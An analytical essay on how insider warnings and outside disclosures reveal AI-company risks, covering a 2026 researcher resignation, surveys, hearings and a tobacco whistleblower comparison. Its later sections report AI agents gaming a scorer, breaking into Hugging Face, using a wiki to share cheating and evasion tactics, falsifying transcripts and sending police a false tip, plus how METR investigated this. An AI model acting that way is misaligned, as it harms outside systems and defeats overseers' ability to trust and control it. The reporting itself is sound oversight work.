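A more alarming figure appeared in October 2026, when *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey under the headline "82% of AI Workers Stay Quiet on Safety". Movchan Agency ran the survey and published the results on its own blog.

Of those who answered the question, 82% said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

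The headline is stronger than the question supports. The 82% would include an employee who doubted a chatbot's accuracy figures and said nothing, even though nobody was in danger. It would also include someone who kept quiet in a meeting but wrote to the manager an hour later. The figure therefore does not show how many people never reported a safety problem, and it is even weaker evidence of how many would have gone to a regulator or a journalist.

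It also counts anyone who stayed silent even once. If every worker had 20 such concerns and a chance of just over 8% of keeping quiet about each, about 82% of them would have stayed silent at least once, even though the group had voiced nearly 92% of its concerns. A group that almost never speaks up could produce the same 82%. To distinguish these cases, a survey would have to ask how many concerns people had and how many they raised.

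Mousicos calls the respondents "AI workers", which could describe someone who tests unreleased models at OpenAI or someone who adds a chatbot to a shop's website. Applying the figure to the leading companies would require a separate result for their staff and an account of how the agency found them. People unhappy at work may also be more willing to answer such questions, which would raise the figure.

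The survey still provides weak evidence that money and reputation keep some people quiet. The answers about equity fit what former OpenAI staff described in 2024. The answers about blacklisting suggest a fear that changing contracts would not remove, because an employee who wins a retaliation case against one company may still be turned away by others.

Other evidence comes from AI companies but gives no percentages. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a government-commissioned report that found significant safety concerns among workers at some leading AI companies. The report's co-author told TIME that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". The report shows that some worried staff will talk to a researcher, but it cannot show how many others would not.

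A better estimate might come from reviews in which outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that employees may censor themselves in such reviews, but also cite research suggesting that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior management.

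Comparing the concerns staff raise with reviewers against those they report internally would give a rough estimate of how many reach neither. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose a company's hotline receives 20 different safety concerns in a year, reviewers hear 15 in private interviews, and five are on both lists. The hotline received a third of the concerns the reviewers heard, so it probably receives about a third of all concerns, which would make 60 in total. The two lists together contain only 30, so about 30 more would have reached neither the hotline nor the reviewers.

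The true number would probably be higher than this estimate, because people are more likely to raise a concern in one place if they dare to raise it in the other. A company could still publish the estimate without revealing any secrets.

### What former OpenAI staff said after May 2024

In May 2024, OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, but not from confidentiality. This was a rough test of how much evidence the non-disparagement clauses had kept from the public. The most formal opportunity to speak came on 17 September 2024, when a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Insiders' Perspectives".

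The hearing is a smaller test than its title suggests, because only one of the four witnesses listed by Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, had been on OpenAI's staff. That witness, William Saunders, had researched ways to understand and control AI systems and resigned in February 2024, when the company was still using the old exit papers. Helen Toner had been on OpenAI's board, and the other two witnesses had worked at Google and Meta.

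Saunders gave the subcommittee one important new fact, that for long periods engineers could have stolen OpenAI's most advanced models. He did not give dates or describe the weakness, since those details might have helped a thief. Leopold Aschenbrenner had already called OpenAI's security poor that June, but Saunders identified a specific failure that an investigator could look for in the company's records.

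His other statements were less specific or less new. He said OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in testing for dangerous capabilities, but named no model or test. He also told senators that OpenAI's latest system could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had announced that system days before, seven months after he left, so he was presumably relying on public information. The rest was mainly forecasts and policy advice, including his view that OpenAI would not be ready in time for AI able to do most human jobs.

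*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) focuses on what people inside AI companies believe. Toner wrote that many of them thought they could build AI roughly as smart as a human within 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could take as little as one to three. They also believed that it could be extremely dangerous. Toner was well placed to know these private opinions, so her testimony is useful evidence of them. But when she wrote that launch dates sometimes determine how much safety work gets done, she named no company and gave no example. She was also a former director, not one of the employees whom OpenAI had released.

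Two researchers left OpenAI after it had dropped the clause, and their statements show what people said without it. Meyer (2024) reported both cases in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. Miles Brundage, who led the team preparing for human-level AI, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving. He said that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish, a factual claim about the flow of evidence. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for such AI, and that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. His judgement about readiness is an opinion, but his more interesting claim, that the leaders shared it, is a factual one.

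Suchir Balaji, who had left OpenAI in August, accused the company of breaking copyright law when it trained its models. His argument was mostly legal and mathematical. It concerned the rights of writers and publishers rather than the dangers that safety researchers worry about, although he also thought chatbots were doing society more harm than good.

The most specific claim about safety testing in Meyer's article came from anonymous sources, who said OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, a major new model, before its launch. Such a claim is easy to check against company records, and it gives outsiders something to ask about. Meyer does not say whether the sources still worked at OpenAI.

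### Why so few new facts came out

One explanation is that former staff had little to reveal. They knew best the systems of 2024 and earlier, which were far less capable than today's. Much of their concern was a forecast that later models would be dangerous, not secret evidence they could disclose. OpenAI also published some of its own test results. If former staff had known of a near-disaster, at least one of them might have found a way to tell the public.

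The other explanation is that they still kept quiet because they feared breaching confidentiality, among other things. Like Daniel Kokotajlo, who had never signed the exit agreement, they could now criticise OpenAI but were still bound not to reveal what they had seen there.

We would expect few facts to come out under either explanation, so we can't choose between them from the number alone. The kind of material that came out is more informative. Former staff who gave their names mostly offered criticism and forecasts, which the release had made safe to share. The most specific facts came from Saunders, who was speaking to Congress, and from anonymous sources. This is roughly what we would expect if confidentiality still mattered.

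Saunders's evidence does not show that the release worked, either. Even the old exit agreement let people give information to government agencies, so he might have been able to tell senators about the security gaps without the release, though it is uncertain whether that exception covered a Senate subcommittee.

The people OpenAI released may also have had less to say than those who were never bound. Staff who felt most strongly about warning the public had the best reason to refuse the exit agreement, as Kokotajlo did. If so, those who signed would include more people with mild concerns or none, and outsiders could infer less about the whole group from their silence after the release.

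The release also did not make critics independent of OpenAI. Meyer reports that the company offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to models for his outside work. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or make people doubt it.

Some former staff may have taken evidence privately to a regulator, which would not show up in any count of public statements. Others may have wanted to get on with a new job, so it is risky to assume that everyone who stayed quiet was either frightened or satisfied.

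Confidentiality probably kept a good deal of ordinary but useful evidence from the public, such as how long tests took, which ones teams skipped and what executives said when staff objected. There is much less reason to think that former staff in 2024 were concealing proof of an imminent catastrophe. That conclusion does not carry over to later staff, who have worked with much more capable models and seen more serious incidents.

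OpenAI or any other developer could run a better test by releasing current and former staff from confidentiality on one narrow subject, such as whether the company completed every safety test it had promised before launching a model. Staff could answer without revealing how the model works. If hundreds of people were clearly free to answer and nobody reported a missing test, their silence would be much better evidence than anything available now.

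## Weighing a public warning from an insider

When an AI company employee speaks publicly, outsiders have a specific claim to examine instead of having to guess what staff know. How much to believe it depends on what the speaker was in a position to see and whether the claim is a statement of fact, a forecast or an opinion. It also depends on whether documents or other witnesses support it, what the speaker gains or loses by making it, and whether anyone else can test it.

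The most important consideration in weighing an insider's warning is whether others can test it. A bitter junior employee with a genuine test log is more useful to science than an honest director without one, because anyone can check the log. When nobody can test a claim, listeners judge it by the speaker's job and character, and they probably view both more favorably if they already agree with the claim.

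Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a good test case for weighing an insider's public warning. It reached far more people than any earlier resignation from an AI company, and Coxon published no documents.

### What Coxon claimed

Coxon, then 27, posted seven messages on X on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that quotes much of the thread, reports that the first message had 169 million views by 13 September.

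In the messages, Coxon gave an opinion, that neither company is "acting responsibly", and a forecast, quoted by Fortune, that there will soon be "superhuman systems that can hack anything". He also made a factual claim about what AI developers believe, which is the closest of his claims to insider evidence. He wrote that they sincerely believe AI "could kill us all" before 2030, and that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. However, he named nobody and described no particular conversation.

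Most readers may never have seen that message. It had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduced it, while the opening message already had more than 100 million.

People who passed on the warning also tended to drop the word "could". In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026), a physicist objects to repeating the warning as if it set a date for extinction. For AI to cause extinction by 2030, dangerous abilities would have to appear, someone would have to deploy them, and they would have to defeat every safeguard and then kill everyone. Each step needs its own argument. Multiplying guesses for the steps can mislead, because the steps may depend on each other. When three steps each have a 50% chance, the chance of all three is 12.5% if they are independent, but 50% if they always happen together.

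Coxon was more careful and more informative in an interview the next day. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His admission that he had not seen this happen weakens the charge of irresponsibility, which is mainly about the whole project and where it is heading. It also makes him more believable, since someone who only wanted to hurt Anthropic would have left it out.

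In the same interview, Coxon said that models detect when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This was his best-supported claim, but it was already public knowledge. Other scientists could check it, and many had done so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published seven months earlier, had found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often.

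### What he was in a position to see

Critics attacked Coxon's short time at Anthropic. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios he had been there four months. That is consistent with his statement that he left two months before his equity would have started to vest, which happens after six months at Anthropic. But paddo cites a report that he joined only in July, and Anthropic does not appear to have settled the matter.

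The dispute matters less than it seems to, because Coxon had spent most of the previous three years doing the same kind of work at OpenAI. A pretraining researcher sees how quickly models improve and hears what colleagues think about it, but has less reason to see the results of biological-weapons tests or to know what the board discusses. Coxon is therefore a fairly good witness on the pace of progress and the mood among researchers, and a weaker one on how well the safeguards work.

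### Which colleagues agreed, and with what

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic safety researchers supported the account. Joe Benton called it "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, later told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, stopped well short of agreeing and wrote that the time "calls for extreme caution".

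These replies strongly support Coxon's claim about what insiders believe. Hubinger was describing his own views, and he did so under his own name before Amodei had made it safe. A few hours after the first post, readers no longer had to rely on Coxon for the claim that at least some senior people at Anthropic were afraid.

They are much weaker support for the forecast itself. The three researchers work at one company, read the same papers and argue with the same people. Anthropic also attracts staff who already worry about AI. If they share a mistaken assumption, asking a fourth colleague will not reveal it.

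### The companies' answers and Coxon's contracts

Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to paddo, and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. Anthropic's answer does not contradict Coxon, because safeguards can be among the strongest in the industry and still be too weak. As Stanciuc noted, Coxon had called the safety work inadequate for the pressure the companies are under, not fake.

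Coxon and Amodei disagreed mainly about what to do. Coxon wrote that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In an essay published four days later, Amodei argued for controlling the pace of development but wrote that this did not mean halting training.

No public account appears to mention a contract that stopped Coxon from criticising either company, and he plainly felt free to do so. But he was almost certainly still bound by confidentiality at both, since AI companies routinely require it when people join. His thread contains no test results either because he had none to reveal or because he was not allowed to reveal them. An outsider cannot tell which, and should not count the missing evidence for or against him.

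Coxon could remove some of the doubt without publishing a secret. If he knew of a test that went badly, he could give its date and the model's name to California's Attorney General or a member of Congress, who could then ask the company for the records.

### What he gained and lost

Coxon gave up his unvested equity and said he was leaving the industry. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He attacked OpenAI even though he still owns equity in it, which gave him good financial reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's success would make him richer, and the company may control when he can sell.

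He did gain attention and influence. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared it within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Some sceptics saw this as a coordinated campaign. The timing suggests he had talked to a journalist beforehand, but almost anybody who wanted people to notice a resignation would do that. Payment from an advocacy group would matter more, though paddo found the claims about such funding weak.

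The sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere but no evidence that he was right, because people also give up careers for mistaken beliefs.

### More than 1,100 signatures

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to Lichtenberg, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and the letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment.

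The letter has too many signatures, 1,100, to be explained by a few people being unusually prone to alarm, though a single resignation could be explained that way. Suppose 5,000 people work on advanced AI, and one in 1,000 is so prone to alarm that they would resign and warn the world however safe the technology was. The chance that at least one such person exists is more than 99%, so we should expect a resignation of this kind even if there is no danger.

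But signing the letter took much less sacrifice than resigning. When a company's founders sign, an employee has little to fear from adding their name, and some may have signed because their friends did. The request was also mild enough that someone could support having the tools to slow down without believing that extinction is likely or that anyone should use the tools now. The letter is good evidence that concern about the pace of AI is common inside the companies, but it reveals little about how worried each person is. Like Coxon's thread, it gave the public no new test results.

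It also drew much less attention. Lichtenberg found the political response to Coxon faster and more bipartisan than the response to the letter or any earlier resignation. But the size of the audience is plainly a bad measure of how much a witness knows. Jan Leike was more senior than Coxon and closer to the safety work. When he left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about one million.

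### The critics' case

Some critics think the warning is wrong. The security writer Nathan Hamiel, in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), called it "absolutely preposterous" and suggested that people inside AI companies absorb the belief from each other. A senior House Democrat told Axios anonymously that people who present extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

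Hamiel's point about shared beliefs is the main reason not to treat Anthropic's researchers as independent witnesses, but it does not show that the belief is false. Insiders could have adopted it from one another or formed it by watching the models, and an outsider would need to see the evidence behind it to know which.

A more popular criticism is that fear of AI helps the companies selling it, because a product that might end the world seems very powerful. *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026) points out that the latest alarm came just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

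This fits the companies better than it fits Coxon, who had given up his Anthropic equity and suggested a ban that would hurt both firms. Tenbarge could answer that his motives don't matter, since the companies might also benefit from a sincere warning. But critics disagree about whether such warnings help or hurt the companies. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei on 5 October to complain of "panic-inducing commentary", as reported in *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026). Moreno could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might kill them. If he is right that the warnings conflict with a share sale, they would be a poor way to promote it.

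A fairly good answer to Moreno's question is that a company that sells shares has to tell investors about serious risks. If its leaders privately feared a catastrophe and said nothing, they could face a lawsuit for misleading buyers. Moreno wrote that Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and investors would surely want to know that.

The strongest criticism is that Coxon added no evidence. Benthall argues that risk should be broken down into a hazard, the things exposed to it and how vulnerable they are, and that "AI" is far too vague to be a hazard. Benthall also asks what Marks could have meant by outcomes "similarly bad" to extinction. Coxon does not answer questions like these in the posts, and a reader who was undecided about extinction on 7 September had little new reason to change their mind by the 10th.

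Supporters can rightly reply that it is unfair to demand documents from someone whose contracts forbid releasing them. That is a reason to change the contracts, but the forecast is still unsupported. They can also reply that the thread usefully showed how seriously senior staff take the danger. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence was more valuable than anything Coxon wrote, and he might not have made it that week without Coxon.

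At a hearing in New York, the privacy group EPIC urged officials to deal with the harm AI is already doing. A warning about extinction could draw attention away from that harm, though it could also bring lawmakers to a hearing they would otherwise have skipped.

### What changed in Congress

Within three days of the posts, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Most were Democrats. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee.

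Much of this had started before the posts. Senate Majority Leader John Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on AI legislation "for quite a while", and Cruz mentioned this bill after the posts. Senator Bernie Sanders, who promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, had also already been working on one. Congressional leaders showed little urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November election, and the one related bill that Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring to a vote concerned data centres.

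The summer's incidents are the main alternative explanation for any change that followed Coxon's warning. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into real computer systems. BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), a Reuters report, found the reaction to Coxon broader than that to earlier staff warnings, but also attributed the calls for tighter rules partly to the incidents.

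The order of events helps a little in explaining the reaction. Leike and Sharma gave similar warnings before the incidents, and Congress barely responded. The incidents alone produced a large staff letter and some calls for regulation. The broad reaction came only when Coxon's warning followed the incidents, so it may have required both. People who had just read about escaped AI agents had a reason to believe Coxon, and lawmakers now had a specific person and a quotation to respond to. However, Hubinger's reply was also new, and we can't tell from one episode whether the incidents, the warning or the reply mattered most.

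The resignation's effect on the companies is also hard to isolate. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said within days of it that AI development needed to slow down. But senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI had already signed the July letter, and Amodei's essay cited the Hugging Face attack. Coxon probably influenced the timing of their statements more than their views.

### The New York hearing

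The clearest effect was in New York, where the City Council questioned the companies on 5 October. Council Speaker Julie Menin invited Coxon along with Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear after Menin's office warned it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Musk's company SpaceXAI received a subpoena, but Menin's office did not expect it to send anyone.

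Coxon went further than he had in September. He said humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. His starkest sentence in the thread had been about what other people believed, but this was his own forecast. It is much higher than Hubinger's seems to be, although losing control and extinction are different events.

Menin asked each company to estimate the chance of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that she did not know, and that it did not matter whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best", according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Menin was too harsh on Dwyer for refusing to invent a number. Dwyer also said that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case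 that people can keep them under control. Outsiders can hold OpenAI to that standard, and asking to see the case for its latest model would have been more useful.

The council was considering bills that would make companies disclose more about their AI tools, require outside approval of some systems, and give whistleblowers a share of fines. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) linked the hearing to a series of break-ins by AI agents, including at federal agencies. Menin told Chen that whistleblowers "are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI". That gives whistleblowers too much credit, since academics had published warnings for years and Hugging Face announced its own breach.

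Menin's invitation to current staff to bring information, publicly or in confidence, may matter more than the speeches. Coxon did not give the council evidence of a serious danger, but a current employee could. New York's section 740 treats an elected local council as a public body, so someone who works in the state could bring it such evidence with legal protection, normally after telling a supervisor.

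### What the polls can and cannot detect

In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who thought AI was harming society rose only 3 points between August and September. The August poll came after the Hugging Face break-in, so it already reflected some of the reaction to that. It came before OpenAI's later disclosures, which reached the public in the same month as Coxon's posts.

The polls are also too small to detect a modest effect. If each has a margin of error of 3 points, the margin for the difference between them is about 4 points (3 times the square root of 2). Coxon could have changed the minds of one adult in 50, or about five million people, without the polls detecting it. His 169 million views don't show how many people he persuaded either, because they include repeat views and readers in other countries.

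A better method would be to show the posts to a random half of a survey sample and ask everybody the same questions a week later. Also showing Hubinger's reply to some of that half would show whether people respond to the warning itself or to its confirmation by somebody still at the company. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

### Jeffrey Wigand and the tobacco papers

Jeffrey Wigand's case shows the effect a warning can have when documents support it. Wigand was head of research at Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest US cigarette maker, from 1989 until the company dismissed him in March 1993. His severance came with a confidentiality agreement. The company later accused him of breaking it and sued. He signed a stricter agreement because he needed the health insurance for a sick daughter.

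Wigand nevertheless gave an interview to the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in August 1995. CBS's lawyers warned that Brown & Williamson could sue the network for "tortious interference", in this case for persuading Wigand to break his contract. CBS could have defended itself against a libel claim by proving that the story was true, but that might not have helped against this one. CBS was also in the middle of a $5.4 billion sale to Westinghouse, which a huge lawsuit could have threatened. In November it broadcast a version without the interview.

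A contract between a company and one former employee had thus kept CBS from airing the interview, although CBS had never signed it. The evidence came out through Mississippi's lawsuit against the tobacco industry, in which Wigand testified that month despite a Kentucky court order against him. The Wall Street Journal published the testimony in January 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview on 4 February.

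Wigand specifically accused the company of using ammonia compounds to increase the effect of nicotine and of keeping a suspected carcinogen in pipe tobacco after he objected. He also said that its chief executive had lied to Congress about addiction. Chemists could test the tobacco, but the company's own papers were better evidence, and they were already public. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had secretly copied about 4,000 pages, and University of California researchers analysed them in a medical journal in July 1995. In a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer had written, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug."

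Brown & Williamson answered with a 500-page file attacking Wigand's character. The Wall Street Journal investigated and found many of its allegations unproven. By then his character mattered less, because people who distrusted him could read the memo.

| | Coxon's posts | *Pacing the Frontier* | Wigand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Pretraining researcher, three years at two companies | More than 1,100 staff, including company founders | Head of research for four years |
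| Kind of claim | Mostly opinion and forecast | Request to the government | Facts about products and executives |
| Support | Colleagues confirmed the private fears | Number and seniority of signatories | Company documents and testimony under oath |
| Cost of speaking | Unvested equity and a career in AI | Low, because leaders signed too | Lawsuit, threat to health insurance, attacks on his character |
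| Can others test it? | Only a small part | The signatures, but not the reasons | Yes |

The comparison is limited because Wigand and the documents established what the tobacco companies had known, not whether their products were harmful. Scientists had already agreed by 1964 that smoking kills, and the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1988 that nicotine is addictive. The companies' knowledge was what mattered in court, and proof of it helped the states win a settlement worth about $206 billion in 1998. A leaked memo in which AI executives admitted to fearing extinction would similarly prove what they believed, but it would add less than the tobacco papers did because Hubinger and Amodei have already said as much in public. Proof that the fear is justified would have to come from the models.

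### Whether scientists changed their minds

There is no sign that Coxon changed scientific opinion about AI danger, and little reason to expect a change, because scientists already knew that many of their colleagues were worried. In an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome, depending on how the question was worded. Hubinger's estimate would have been unremarkable among theirs. To detect a change, someone would have to repeat the survey, and no repeat since September appears to be public.

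The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing the field has to a statement of what scientists agree on. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. It appeared in February, before the summer's incidents and Coxon's posts. Its contributors rely on published research, including the companies' own papers and safety documents, rather than on what individual employees say about the mood at work.

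The experts also acknowledge that companies hold test results they cannot see. When companies publish such results, the experts use them. The 2026 edition notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Outsiders know this because the companies disclosed it. The review would not have included a similar result that a company kept unpublished, however many employees were worried about it.

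## Evidence that comes out without a whistleblower

Information that an AI company keeps to itself can become public without an employee revealing it. Victims of an incident may notice it, outside researchers may find traces online, regulators and courts can demand records, and the company may decide to publish. If these routes work well, restrictions on employees' speech do less harm than they seem to. Enough AI incidents became public in 2026 for outsiders to check how often an insider was needed.

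### Who revealed the incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face became public because the company announced it. OpenAI's agents attacked the site between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, according to technology company noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents the next day and said so publicly on 21 July, after Hugging Face had reported the breach.

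One disclosure then led to another. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and announced on 30 July that three of its models had compromised systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the tests connected to the internet. A later scan brought the number of incidents to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

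Outside researchers found the next case in late August, while searching the internet for unauthorised AI activity. They came across more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. AI agents had turned it into a message board for sharing ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing, according to Geo News' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), a Reuters report. About half the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs and repeated visits by OpenAI staff after the episode also suggested a link. Within days of the researchers' report, Fortune (2026) counted 12 more affected websites.

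On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described Claude acting without permission on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case from July, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

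The table lists these and other incidents at the two companies. The delay runs from the start of each incident to its first public report. The Australian, Philadelphia and Georgia cases also appear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a lawsuit against five AI companies that cites press reports for each case.

| Incident | Company | Who revealed it | Delay |
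|---|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI | The victim | 10 days at most |
| Agents took over a research cluster, 13–19 July | OpenAI | OpenAI, 5 August | About 3 weeks |
| Agents used a German-language wiki as a message board, from May | OpenAI | Outside researchers, 4 September | 3–4 months |
| Agents gathered on 12 more websites | OpenAI | Outside researchers, by 9 September | Unknown |
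| An agent got into an Australian government health database | OpenAI | Unclear, in the press by 23 September | Unknown |
| Incidents on US government websites | OpenAI | Unclear, in the press by 25 September | Unknown |
| Models compromised three organisations during tests | Anthropic | Anthropic, 30 July | Unknown |
| A model sent police a false murder tip, July | Anthropic | Anthropic, 9 October | 10–14 weeks |
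| A model got past a paywall to Georgia's vote counts | Anthropic | Unclear, in the press by 25 October | Unknown |

Of the six cases with a clear origin, a victim revealed one, outside researchers revealed two, and the companies revealed three. None of these disclosures required an employee to break a confidentiality agreement. Even if insiders revealed the other three cases, whose origins are unclear, they would account for only a third of the list.

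Freer speech would not always have brought the news out much sooner. An employee who speaks out can save only the time between someone at the company noticing an incident and the public hearing of it. For Hugging Face, that was about two days. For the wiki, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, a fraction of the three or four months that passed before the public heard.

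But the public knows about those weeks only because these people talked. The researchers could show what the agents had written, but not when OpenAI found out. Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely for such activity and met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said claims that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation were false. Outsiders can discover an incident, but they can rarely learn how a company handled it unless somebody inside tells them.

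### The incidents that nobody outside could see

The table includes only incidents that someone disclosed. Eight of the nine involved a website or computer system outside the company, where a stranger might notice something. OpenAI revealed the ninth, the takeover of its research cluster, after the connected attack on Hugging Face had become public.

Suppose AI companies have 100 serious incidents in a year, of which 40 affect outside systems and 60 stay within the company. If half of the outside incidents but only 5% of the internal ones become public, the public hears of 23 incidents, and 20 of them (87%) involve outside systems. The other 77 stay hidden, 57 of them internal, and someone who saw only the public incidents could wrongly conclude that outsiders find nearly everything. These numbers are invented, but a list of known incidents would look much the same whether the number of hidden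 ones was small or very large.

There are signs that it is not small. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies before the summer's disclosures. The complaint in the lawsuit against the five companies alleges, citing reports, that they were investigating thousands of cases in which models acted without human control.

Many of the dangers that insiders describe have no outside victim. Nobody at another company could have noticed the weak access controls that William Saunders reported at OpenAI, or a skipped safety test. The wiki's agents were also unusually easy to trace because they posted in public under names that pointed to their maker. Even then, the researchers acknowledged gaps in their understanding of what the agents had done, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

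### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Third-party evaluation is meant to uncover evidence that the public cannot see. An outside organisation agrees on a list of questions with the company, examines internal records and publishes its findings, usually after the company has checked the text for secrets. The most detailed example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the attack on Hugging Face and was published on 26 August.

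Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board the agents had used to communicate. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

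With these records, METR could explain how the attack came about:

1. OpenAI gave the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent has to use a particular flaw to capture a piece of data called a flag. By its makers' estimate, 30–40% of the target programs cannot be beaten that way.
2. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.
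3. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had got them.
4. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Hugging Face could not have established that motive from its own logs, and an employee's recollection would have been much weaker evidence than the agents' messages. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of at least 7% of the transcripts it examined, so even a company's internal records of its models need checking.

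METR had a good way to test whether OpenAI had given it enough transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI shared a much larger one. METR then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

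### What METR could not check

OpenAI chose the period METR could study, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. METR could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. It had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. It also could not run new tests on the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

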